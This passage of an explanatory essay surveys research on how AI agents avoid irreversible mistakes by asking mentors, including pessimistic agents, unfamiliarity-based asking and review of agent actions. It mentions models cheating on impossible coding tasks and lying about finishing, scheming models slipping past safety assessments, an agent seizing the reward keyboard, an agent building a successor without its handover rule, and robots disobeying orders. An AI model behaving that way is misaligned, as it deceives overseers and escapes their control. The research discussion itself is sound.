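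The real ways out all give the agent something beyond its own experience:

- **Prior knowledge.** Someone tells the agent which actions are catastrophic, or gives it a policy already known to be safe.
- **Resets.** Someone returns the agent to the start after a mistake, or the environment always offers a way back. The agent can then afford to find out by trying.
- **A mentor.** A person who knows the right action shows it to the agent, which never has to try the wrong one.

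A language model starts with more prior knowledge than the agent in the proof, because its training data includes many accounts of what happens to people who delete databases. That general knowledge may include the fact that deleting an only copy is a disaster, but not the local fact of whether this is the only copy. Plaut and colleagues argue that laboratory training with resets has a similar limit, because a sufficiently general agent will eventually encounter situations the laboratory did not contain.

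### Severity, reversibility and time to review

People may call a decision high-stakes because the harm could be severe, because it could be impossible to undo, or because it could take effect before anyone can review it. These properties often occur together, but not always.

| Decision | Severity | Can people undo it? | Time to review before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a colleague an email with a typo | Slight | No | None |
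| The PocketOS deletion | A 30-hour outage | Yes, from Railway's own copies | None |
| Deleting an only copy, with a 48-hour delay | Severe | Only during the delay | 48 hours |
| A surgical robot cutting the wrong artery | Possibly fatal | Often not | Almost none |
| Releasing a powerful AI system on the strength of mistaken safety research | Possibly catastrophic | Perhaps not | Weeks or months |

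Christiano's ρ combines severity, reversibility and time to review into one number. It already allows for any repair that is still possible, such as cancelling a deletion during a delay. A single number is convenient for a regret bound, but a developer can't work out from it what to change. Narrower permissions limit severity, backups make harm reversible, and delays give people time to review. Each of these measures can improve one factor without changing the other two. Some don't work in medicine, where a backup can't undo harm to a patient and a 48-hour delay isn't practical during surgery.

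In practice, unlike in the 2016 model of learning with catastrophes, people have time to review many of the gravest decisions, but they may not recognise a mistake.

### Research that has to be right the first time

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine such a decision in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They consider a popular plan for aligning artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), in which AI agents research how to align the next, slightly more capable generation. People and agents then combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new generation is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which help to assess the generation after them.

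None of the experiments in this process has to be dangerous, and reviewers can spend months on the results. But if the assessment is too optimistic, the developer may release a misaligned system before anyone discovers the error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no research agent tries to sabotage the work.

Scientists usually correct their errors when they run into them later. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains why alignment researchers may not be able to do this. Tests that measure an outcome directly are often dangerous, and safe tests often measure something else. For example, giving patients a new drug shows whether it works but may kill some of them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may give misleading results. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can move gradually from safe tests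 to direct ones, starting with a simulated trading account, then a real one, then a whole company. No one can test whether a superintelligence is aligned by releasing it, because if it is misaligned, it will be too late to update the weights after the catastrophe.

Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically flawed on such questions. If so, agents trained on human approval will make fewer of the mistakes that reviewers notice but keep making the ones that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about new kinds of input, which online training may help agents handle. But online training cannot supply correct judgements that the reviewers lack.

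Combining evidence from several studies creates a further risk, because the studies may share errors. Suppose ten studies each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a scheming agent. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. Now suppose they all rely on the same assumption about how models behave, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and that all ten miss the agent if it is. The chance that they all miss it rises to at least 5 per cent, more than 8,000 times as high. So even if each study is sound on its own terms, treating them as independent can make people far too confident in the overall assessment. Shared errors are more likely when the research agents have the same weights and training data, and some of the connections between studies may be hard for anyone to spot.

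The risk also accumulates over generations. If each handover had an independent 2 per cent chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake over twenty handovers would be about 33 per cent.

The evidence for the argument is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of trials on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing such a task in 29 per cent. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but testers caught it. The argument is about errors that nobody catches, which are hard to count.

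One could also reasonably object that early failures may be survivable. If each generation is only a little more capable than the last, a flawed assessment might let through an agent that misbehaves visibly and does limited harm, and researchers would learn from it. Bowkis and colleagues agree that people can test alignment methods on systems weaker than themselves at low risk. Griffin thinks much depends on how far those lessons carry over to superhuman systems and how smoothly capabilities grow. The objection is persuasive for the early handovers, but it fails at the first generation whose mistakes people could not survive. The developer would have to recognise that generation before deploying it.

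## How can an agent avoid irreversible mistakes by asking for help?

An agent can avoid the Heaven or Hell problem by asking a mentor for help, but it has to work out when to ask. Asking about every decision saves no work, and waiting until something has gone wrong means learning by trial and error again. So the agent has to recognize, before it acts, when it doesn't know enough to act alone.

Researchers have proved results for two such signs. An agent can ask for help when its plan would end in disaster under some plausible account of the world, or when the situation is too different from those where the mentor has already shown it what to do.

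### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents a pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst case among the world-models it still finds plausible. Each world-model takes the agent's past actions and observations, along with its next action, and gives probabilities for its next observation and reward.

The agent gives every world-model a weight, which is the probability it assigns to that model being true. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of the models that predicted the observation well and lower the others. The set of models can be infinite, as long as it contains the true environment. Most earlier work on avoiding unforeseen failures assumed that an agent keeps returning to a limited number of states. Cohen and Hutter drop this assumption because an agent in a complex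 world rarely sees the same situation twice.

To choose a plan, the agent takes models in order from most to least probable until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its pessimism (an agent with β = 0.95 is 95 per cent pessimistic). It values each plan by the lowest expected future reward under any of these models, and picks the plan with the highest value.

Suppose an agent has to free space on a full server and can delete either of two folders. Three models have nearly all the weight, and many others share the remaining 0.02. Values run from 0 to 1.

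| What the model predicts | Weight | Running total | Value of deleting either folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both folders are spare copies | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| Deletion slows the service for a day | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Each folder holds the only copy of some records | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0 |

At β = 0.80, the top two models are enough because their total is 0.90, so the agent leaves out the disaster model. The worst-case value of deleting a folder is then 0.8, and the agent will almost certainly go ahead. At β = 0.95, the agent has to include the disaster model for the total to pass β, and both plans have a worst-case value of 0. An agent always defers to the mentor when its best plan has a worst-case value of 0.

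When the worst-case value is above 0, the agent's decision to defer is partly random. The agent also has a set of mentor-models, which are guesses about how the mentor behaves, weighted by how well they fit the mentor's past actions. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their weights, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random positive margin.

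Say the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, and the draw gives the mentor a value of 0.85. At β = 0.80, the mentor is ahead by only 0.05, so the agent defers with probability 2.5 per cent. Now suppose the agent could also leave both folders alone at β = 0.95, for a value of 0.3 under every model. The mentor would be ahead by 0.55, so the agent would defer with probability 27.5 per cent and otherwise leave the folders alone.

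The agent learns from what happens when the mentor acts. If the mentor deletes a folder and no records disappear, the weight of the disaster model drops to 0. If all the other models predicted this outcome equally well, the top two now have weights of 0.65 and 0.33. These weights add up to more than 0.95, so the agent can make the next such decision alone.

### What the pessimistic agent guarantees

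In the long run, the pessimistic agent's expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's. The probability that it asks for help also tends to 0, because it asks when the mentor might do much better, and that possible advantage disappears over time.

The safety result applies to any event that has never happened before and that a program can check for within a fixed limit on time and memory. If β is close enough to 1, then with a probability as close to 1 as the designers like, the agent will never be the first to cause the event. Either the event never happens, or an action by the mentor causes it first.

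Designers do not have to describe the event, or even think of it. For any event E, the agent's set includes a shadow model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can lower the shadow model's weight relative to the true model's. If β is high enough to include the shadow model, every plan that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses a plan with a higher worst-case value, or asks for help if no plan has a higher one.

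The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the shadow model's starting weight. If w is one in a million, the designers must set β to at least 0.99999999 to keep this bound at or below 1 per cent. A common choice of starting weights halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program. One in a million then corresponds to about 20 bits, or less than three characters of text. A program that simulates the world and checks for a catastrophe would be far longer, so its weight would be far smaller. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a long period before the agent starts would raise the true model's weight. The shadow model's weight would rise in proportion, so only the extra bits that describe E would still keep it low.

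The agent can also do better than its mentor. In a toy case, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 1/2, earning an average of 0.75. To match the mentor at every step, the agent has to choose the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. If it alternated between the two actions, its future rewards would be worth slightly less than 0.75 whenever the worse action came next, because earlier rewards count for more. For realistic tasks, Cohen and Hutter give only an informal argument. They think that people very often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain, and that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns.

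Pessimism might also help when the reward is badly specified. Suppose an operator in Oxford types the agent's rewards on a keyboard. Two world-models fit everything the agent has seen. In one, the reward depends on how satisfied the operator is, and in the other, it depends on which number somebody types. An ordinary reward maximiser could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models can expect no more reward from seizing the keyboard than a dissatisfied operator would give it. Cohen and Hutter are cautious about this argument and think reassuring arguments should be held to a higher standard of rigour than worrying ones.

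As β approaches 1, the agent also becomes very unlikely to take any action that the mentor would never take, if a program can check for such actions within the limits. Developers of language models already use a looser version of this rule. During reinforcement learning, they penalise a model for moving away from a base model that only predicts text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) identifies a weakness in this safeguard when the base model is a Bayesian predictor, and proposes "Don't do anything I mightn't do" as a stricter rule.

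### The price of pessimism

Nobody can run the pessimistic agent with a realistic set of world-models, because the calculations are intractable. Cohen and Hutter offer it as an ideal for practical systems to approximate, and an approximation might lose the guarantees. The results about reward and asking for help also hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get there.

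This is a serious gap because safety requires a high β. For any β below 1, the agent eventually stops asking, but with β = 0.99999999 it might keep asking for its whole working life. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen describes the worst case with an imagined adversary who looks for a plausible story in which the agent's plan ends badly. If the adversary can find such a story for every action, the agent cannot act. More data helps because the stories have to be consistent with some courses of action having turned out fine. Nobody has shown that some value of β is both high enough to be safe and low enough to be useful.

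*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar protection from a simpler design. Its agent maximises ordinary expected reward instead of worst-case reward. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward could be as low as −M, where M is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. If a plan would otherwise earn the maximum of 1, a probability p of receiving −M forever lowers the plan's value to 1 − (M + 1)p. With M = 999, the agent hands over control once p reaches 0.2 per cent.

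The agent also follows a mentor for short periods at random times, to learn strategies it would not risk trying alone. These periods grow longer but much rarer. Under the schedule in the proof, with a discount factor of 0.9 (each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth), the mentor is in control for about 19 per cent of steps around the millionth step and 3 per cent around the billionth.

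Ebtekar and Cohen prove a bound on how slowly the agent learns, which the 2020 result lacks. The number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. If M is large enough, the agent never causes an event E before a mentor does, and the required M no longer depends on how complicated the world is. The required M still doubles with every extra bit in the description of E. With a larger M, the agent also leaves the first few repeats of E to the mentors, so one careless act by a mentor is not enough to let the agent cause E.

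This agent is not computable either, and it treats good and bad surprises the same way. It will not achieve results that no mentor can achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen call for experiments to find out whether some value of M gives an acceptable balance between safety and performance.

### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues do not use world-models. They object that Bayesian methods need the starting set of possible worlds to include the true one, and need calculations that a computer can finish. A short list of possible worlds satisfies both requirements, but it is rarely realistic.

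In one model for avoiding catastrophe, the agent receives an input at each step, such as the measurements of a spot on an X-ray. It then either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. The agent never finds out how risky an action was, just as people in real life see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

The agent therefore has to apply the mentor's answers to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that if an action is the mentor's choice for one input, it is almost as good as the mentor's own choice for a similar input. Write μ(x, y) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action y on input x, and m(x) for the mentor's action on x. For some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

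|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

If the mentor says that a 3 mm spot is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location is probably safe to ignore too. With L = 0.05 per millimetre, reusing the answer adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how the designers measure distance. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a measure based only on size will place two cases with very different risks close together. The agent does not need to know L or the right way to describe a case, but it does need an accurate distance to the nearest case it has asked about.

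A mentor and local generalization are not enough on their own. Plaut and colleagues show this with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. They divide that range into sections and choose which action is safe in each section independently, so the agent can't learn about one section from an answer in another. The wrong action is riskiest in the middle of a section and harmless at the edges.

In an example with L = 1, a million steps and 10,000 sections, an agent asks 1,000 times. It asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess on about 900,000 steps and guesses wrong on about 450,000. A wrong guess causes catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. Across all of them, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

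The general theorem covers any agent with sublinear queries, meaning that the share of decisions it asks about shrinks toward zero over time. In the worst case, the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's tends to 1. The published version measures regret by comparing the logarithms of the two chances, and this regret grows without limit. Plaut and colleagues write that the agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is "nearly guaranteed to cause catastrophe".

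### When a few questions are enough

In that worst case, the mentor's answers follow no pattern from one section to the next. The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor follows one of a limited class of rules. For example, it may know that the mentor orders a biopsy for every spot above a certain size, but not what that size is.

The first of the algorithm's two parts is a standard online learning method called Hedge, which gives each candidate rule a weight. At random times, the agent asks the mentor and reduces the weights of the rules that gave a different answer. At other times, it picks a rule at random according to the weights and uses it to propose an action.

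The other part checks whether the mentor has taken the proposed action on a similar input. The agent finds the nearest input where it asked the mentor and the mentor took that action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor.

Suppose the mentor has ignored a 2 mm spot and ordered a biopsy for a 3.2 mm spot. The agent now sees a 3.1 mm spot, and it asks for help unless a case supporting its proposal is within half a millimetre. If it proposes to ignore the spot, only the 2 mm case supports it, and that is too far away, so the agent asks. If it proposes a biopsy, the 3.2 mm case is close enough, and it goes ahead.

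Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm each mistake can do. When the agent chooses a different action from the mentor, the mentor has already chosen the agent's action in a similar case. By local generalization, the extra risk from each mistake is at most L times the threshold distance. The total extra risk is therefore at most the number of mistakes multiplied by this small amount. An agent that plans to run for longer uses a smaller threshold from the start, so its total risk can fall as the number of steps grows.

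For the proof, the class of rules has to satisfy one of two conditions:

- **Finite Littlestone dimension.** An adversary who picks the inputs one at a time can force only a limited number of mistakes. The biopsy rule fails this test, because an adversary can keep choosing sizes close to the unknown cutoff.
- **Finite VC dimension, with smooth inputs.** The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class allows every combination of answers. For the biopsy rule it is 1, because no cutoff leads the mentor to biopsy a smaller spot and ignore a larger one. Smooth inputs come from distributions that are not too concentrated anywhere, so few spots fall very close to the cutoff.

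Ordinary online learning relies on the same conditions. Plaut and colleagues therefore conclude that if an agent can learn a class of rules when mistakes are recoverable, it can also learn them when mistakes are catastrophic, provided it has a mentor and can transfer knowledge between similar inputs.

### How often does the agent have to ask?

If each input consists of n numbers, then over T steps the agent's regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and it asks on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. As T grows, the regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks a question both tend to 0.

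With a million steps and one number per input, the agent asks for help on about 10 per cent of steps and its regret is about 0.01. With ten numbers per input, it asks on about 72 per cent of steps and its regret is about 0.52. In a 2026 follow-up by Plaut and colleagues, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) and the number of questions is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table compares the two results, leaving out constants and logarithms.

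| Numbers per input (n) | Steps (T) | Questions, 2025 result | Regret, 2025 result | Questions, 2026 result | Regret, 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 10% | 0.01 | 3.2% | 0.032 |
| 1 | 1 billion | 3.2% | 0.001 | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1 million | 72% | 0.52 | 53% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1 billion | 61% | 0.37 | 39% | 0.39 |

Under the newer result, the agent asks fewer questions but has slightly higher regret. Neither result works well when each input consists of many numbers, because the agent needs known cases near almost every input it might receive. Ten evenly spaced cases cover a line from 0 to 1 at intervals of 0.1, but covering a ten-dimensional space at the same spacing takes 10 billion. Under the 2025 result, with ten numbers per input, the agent would need 10^42 steps before it was asking for help on only 10 per cent of them. With a thousand numbers per input, it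 would ask on 99.7 per cent of the first million steps.

These figures show how the guarantees scale and do not predict how a real agent would behave. Real inputs often vary in far fewer ways than the raw data could. Two photographs of the same road may differ in millions of pixels only because one car has moved. An agent with a good measure of similarity might need to ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues also expect that giving the agent a set of past cases at the start could greatly improve the bounds, since it would not have to learn everything by asking. But for a system that handles long documents or computer networks, the theorem alone is no reason to expect that a few questions will be enough.

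### Earning reward without falling into traps

A useful agent has to get something done as well as avoid catastrophe, but the 2025 model includes only the second goal. In their follow-up, Plaut and colleagues study an agent that also has to earn reward, in an environment where its actions determine which situations it faces next. Some actions are irreversible, and nobody resets the agent after a mistake.

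Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each runs separately from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent loses nearly all the available reward, and the regret includes that entire loss.

The proof goes through three steps, each of which turns one kind of learning algorithm into another:

1. Start with an algorithm that sees the right answer at every step, and have it ask for the answer only at random times. It makes more mistakes, but the increase is limited.
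2. Add the rule of asking when a case is unfamiliar. The algorithm now avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor.
3. Show that the same algorithm, without any further change, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The last step is surprising because an agent can usually avoid disaster by doing nothing useful. The step works because the algorithm never observes how risky its actions are, so its behaviour cannot depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The safety bound therefore holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization. One can define catastrophe as ending up in a worse situation than the mentor's action would have produced. If the bound on that risk is R, the agent loses at most about R of the available reward per step, and its total loss over T steps is at most (T + 1)R.

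With one number per input and a million steps, R is about 0.032, so the agent might lose about 32,000 out of a possible 1,000,000. With ten numbers per input, it could lose more than half under the bound. Still, as far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first guarantee of its kind for environments with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets.

They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to compute distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and researchers do not know how to build one. It also has to know the class of rules the mentor might follow and observe the full state of its environment. Comparing the candidate rules takes a great deal of computation.

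### Can the agent outperform its mentor?

Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves that an agent can approach the best possible performance even if its mentor is far from the best, as long as the mentor meets two conditions. The mentor must never take an action that leads into a trap, a state that destroys long-term value, and in every state must take the best long-term action with probability greater than ε. Kosoy calls such a mentor ε-sane.

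The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by probability, works out the best policy under that hypothesis, and follows it for a while. Before each action, the agent checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis not yet discarded. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent lets the mentor act and learns from what it sees.

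For example, a surgeon might choose between a standard cut worth 0.8 and a better cut worth 1, and make the better one in only 5 per cent of operations, for an average of 0.81. At first, the agent cannot rule out the hypothesis that the surgeon avoids the better cut because it is dangerous, so it leaves that decision to the surgeon. Once it has seen the surgeon make the better cut in the same state, it can drop the hypothesis. It can then learn from the results which cut is better, make that cut every time and earn close to 1.

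This also explains why the mentor must sometimes take the best action. If the surgeon never made the better cut, the agent could never learn whether that cut was safe. If the surgeon makes it very rarely, the agent may have to hand over many operations before it sees that cut.

As the agent plans further ahead, its average regret tends to 0. With a planning horizon of h steps, regret falls in proportion to h^(−1/4) and the number of decisions it leaves to the mentor grows as h^(1/4). At a horizon of a million, these factors are about 0.03 and 32. But the regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses raised to the power 3/2. With ten hypotheses, that factor is about 32, which cancels the reduction at a horizon of a million even before counting the bound's other factors. The proof also requires a finite number of states and actions, so the agent can meet the same state repeatedly. Plaut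 and colleagues avoid that assumption, but their agent has no guarantee of beating its mentor.

### What the proofs assume

All these results require a safe mentor. Plaut and colleagues limit only the gap between the agent and the mentor, so the agent inherits the mentor's risk. If each of the mentor's actions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the mentor has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million decisions safely, and the theorem guarantees the agent no better odds. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if nobody can provide one, people should perhaps avoid the application.

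The pessimistic agent's guarantee about an event ends once the mentor has caused that event. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that a mentor who takes over has to deal with whatever situation the agent's earlier actions have created. For example, someone who drives safely from the start of a journey may not be safe when handed control in the middle of a skid.

In all of the proofs, the mentor only has to show a safe action, not recognise a dangerous plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that people might trust a mentor not to accidentally cause a complicated disaster, even if the mentor would not recognise the same disaster in someone else's sequence of actions. In many real systems, however, the agent proposes a command and a person approves or refuses it, so the person has to judge the agent's plan instead of making their own.

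The proofs also assume that the mentor answers at once. In each model, the agent asks and the mentor acts within the same step. A surgeon standing beside a robot might answer almost that quickly, but a person who supervises many agents will not. The fleet of agents described earlier makes 1,000 decisions a minute. If it asks about 10 per cent of them and each answer takes one minute, 100 people have to be on duty at all times. The theorems do not cover an agent that abstains because nobody answers.

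Finally, the proofs assume that the agent runs the algorithm as written, so it asks whenever the calculation calls for a question. Today's language models have no such fixed rule in their weights. Whether they ask depends on what their training rewarded, as Composer's needless questions showed. A developer could put a separate program around the model to force it to ask, but that program would need a reliable way to tell which cases are unfamiliar or dangerous.

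Even an agent that follows the rule perfectly might defeat the rule's purpose. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent plans as though it will never hand over control, so it has no incentive to prevent a handover. But it might create a successor that does not have the rule. If the original agent then hands control to a mentor, the mentor may be unable to stop the successor.

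## What does asking before acting add when the agent is more capable than the person asked?

Most proofs about asking for help guarantee that an agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, which is enough when the mentor knows the safe action. But people want highly capable agents partly for decisions where nobody knows the safe action, and the person asked may then understand the proposed action less well than the agent does. Asking can still be worthwhile, because an agent that is better at almost everything can lack a fact that the person knows.

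### What the person knows

Training shapes an agent's judgement using the situations that developers included. A person asked at decision time answers before the harm happens and sees the actual situation. They may know, for instance, that somebody switched off the backups last week.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) works out when a question is worth asking if the agent and the person want the same outcome. In the paper's example, an agent has code that deletes unwanted files. Only the agent knows whether the code suits an old operating system or a new one, and only the person knows which system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

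| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

An agent that never asks can earn 0.5 on average by running only code for the old system. If the agent always asks, a person who doesn't know which code it has does best to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, which earns 1 on average. The best plan is for the agent to run code for the old system without asking and ask only about code for the new one, which earns 1.75 on average. If the agent could also tell the person which code it had, the average would rise to 2.

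Garber and colleagues prove that an agent which already knows everything the person knows has no need to ask. A question is therefore useful only if the person can add something, such as a fact about the computer or about their own wishes. This result assumes that asking takes no time or effort, that the person reasons perfectly and that the two share a goal. If their goals differ, the person's refusal can prevent harm even when the agent knows every relevant fact. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can reduce how often the agent asks under the best plan.

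### Forty hours of attention

Asking also lets people concentrate on a few decisions. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 decisions a week and one reviewer works 40 hours. A reviewer who checked every decision would have an average of 1.44 seconds for each. If the agents refer only 100 decisions, the reviewer has 24 minutes for each.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) treat asking before acting as a complement to scalable oversight, which improves people's judgements but does not determine where to use them. They trained two copies of a language model with 30 billion weights, one as the agent and one as the overseer, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Both received the same reward, with penalties for harm and small deductions for asking and overseeing. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky steps and 3.9 per cent of the safe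 ones.

That is selective, but safe decisions are usually far more common than risky ones. If nearly all of the company's 100,000 decisions are safe, asking about 3.9 per cent of them produces about 3,900 referrals and leaves 37 seconds for each. To keep 24 minutes for each referral, the agents can ask about no more than one safe decision in a thousand. The experiment also used a simulated overseer instead of a human, and by design the task continued or stopped safely whenever the agent asked and the overseer stepped in. It therefore showed that two models can learn where to direct attention, but it did not test whether a person's attention would have stopped the harm.

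Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, answers the objection that asking for help is just scalable oversight. Scalable oversight typically relies on the overseer to identify the problem, whereas Plaut wants to train the agent to identify it and ask for help. Nobody then has to watch every action, and one person might supervise many agents. Plaut accepts that this could become unworkable with too many agents per supervisor, but thinks people should not deploy agents in high-stakes work if they cannot at least partly supervise them.

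This is a good answer to the question of who finds the problem. Someone still has to know what to do about it.

### If people cannot score an action, can they approve it?

If an expert cannot tell whether a plan is good when scoring it for training, it is not obvious why the expert would judge it better just before the agent carries it out.

An expert asked to approve an action has to answer before there are any results, which is a disadvantage compared with someone who can wait to see how past decisions turned out before scoring them. Ziegler told Filan that people could evaluate many of the hardest decisions reasonably well if they could look many years ahead and nothing was optimising against their evaluation.

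The case for asking is stronger if the main obstacle is time. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Shlegeris (2024) argues that researchers think too much about actions that people could never understand. In the more central case, people could understand any one action if they investigated it for long enough, but the system takes too many actions for them to investigate each one. For example, an agent might fix a bug by submitting a change to a large body of code. Given an afternoon to study the code, the tests and everything the agent did along the way, a reviewer may well find a deliberate vulnerability, but will find nothing in 1.44 seconds.

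Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. It seems implausible to him that a dangerous action by such a model would escape notice if the project spent its whole budget checking it, but very plausible that it would escape an ordinary check. If so, referring a few decisions for long reviews directly addresses the problem. The argument weakens as agents become more capable relative to their reviewers, because more time does not help a reviewer who could never understand the plan.

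Judgements made in training could also be given extra time. Shlegeris points out that large models may learn more from each label, meaning each judgement made by the oversight process, in which case developers might do best with far fewer and more expensive labels. If a training judgement also got 24 minutes, the main remaining advantage of asking would be that the answer comes before the harm.

Reviewing an action before it is taken may also be easier than providing a training signal, which has to rank many acceptable actions by quality. A reviewer who only wants to prevent a catastrophe has to separate catastrophic actions from the rest. An engineer may not know which of two database designs will be faster but still notice that one of them deletes the customer records.

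Shlegeris treats latency as a separate problem from the number of labels people can produce. Latency matters for approvals because the agent may have to sit idle until the review ends. In the example above, a reviewer who spends 24 minutes on each referral has no spare time in the week, so if referrals arrive at random, the queue keeps growing. If each review takes exactly 20 minutes, a referral waits 50 minutes of working time on average before its review begins, and if each takes ten minutes, the average wait is under four minutes. The company has to choose between more careful answers and faster ones. In either case, Plaut's agents would need a safe fallback action while they wait.

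### Showing an action and approving one

How far the objection applies depends on what the person has to do. Suppose an agent stops to ask an engineer about its plan to move a company's records to a new database in 4,000 small steps while the service keeps running.

The engineer could show what they would do without having to understand the agent's plan. They might close the service for a night, copy everything and check the copy. But the migration would then be only as good and as safe as one the engineer did alone, and the company would lose a night of business that the agent might have saved.

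Alternatively, the engineer could approve or refuse the agent's plan. The company can then get a migration that no engineer could have carried out, but the engineer has to find the one step in 4,000 that would destroy the records. Scalable oversight is meant to solve this evaluation problem.

Plaut's answer therefore works best for the kind of help that his own theory assumes, in which a mentor demonstrates the action. Some researchers think that relying on human behaviour in this way removes much of the danger. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people would threaten humanity with extinction. In the Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, Christiano agrees that a faithful imitator would not devise an elaborate plan to take over the world unless the person it copied would. But machines and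 people have different abilities, so most realistic systems cannot copy a person exactly in any rich domain. This only matters once the mentor is no longer in control and the agent tries to repeat what it was shown.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how much people give up if an agent always does what it is told. In its model, a person gives an order at each step and sometimes makes mistakes. An obedient robot follows every order, so it can do no better than the person. A second kind of robot uses the orders to estimate what the person values, then takes the action that seems best by that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot of this kind does better on average than the obedient one whenever the person is not perfectly rational, and that it can do so only by disobeying some orders.

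This proof assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the person. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot can mistake a sensible order for an error, and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot becomes more obedient but still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err towards obedience for now. For irreversible actions, that is a reason to make the agent accept a refusal even when it is confident that the person is wrong, because a mistaken override cannot be undone, though accepting a mistaken refusal may waste a good plan.

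A person can also help with less ability than either of these roles seems to need. Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross a small grid, then put lava in three places on its usual route. Their simulated overseer did not know where the goal was and could only replace the agent's move with a random one that did not enter the lava. The two still learned to reach the goal without touching lava, and the overseer stepped in on about 28 per cent of moves.

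The reward explains why they stepped in so often. Entering lava carried a penalty of 50, while asking and overseeing carried penalties of 0.1 each, so a check was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of entering lava by more than about 0.4 percentage points, leaving aside the effect on later moves. But the overseer could always recognise lava, whereas a real person may not recognise the danger. The pair also learned where to be careful by entering lava in simulation, and they could not practise that way on a real database.

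### Refusing what nobody understands

One reply to the evaluation problem is that the reviewer can refuse every proposal they don't understand. They then don't have to work out whether an obscure plan is good. If the fallback action is safe, a refusal at worst misses an opportunity.

Those lost opportunities can be valuable. Suppose an obscure proposal has a 1 per cent chance of doing harm and otherwise brings a benefit. Refusing it is better on average only if the harm would be more than 99 times as large as the benefit. Losing the only copy of a company's records would easily be that harmful, but many other decisions don't risk that much. The rule also gives up the most where the agent is most useful, because the plans that people can't follow include many that they could not have thought of.

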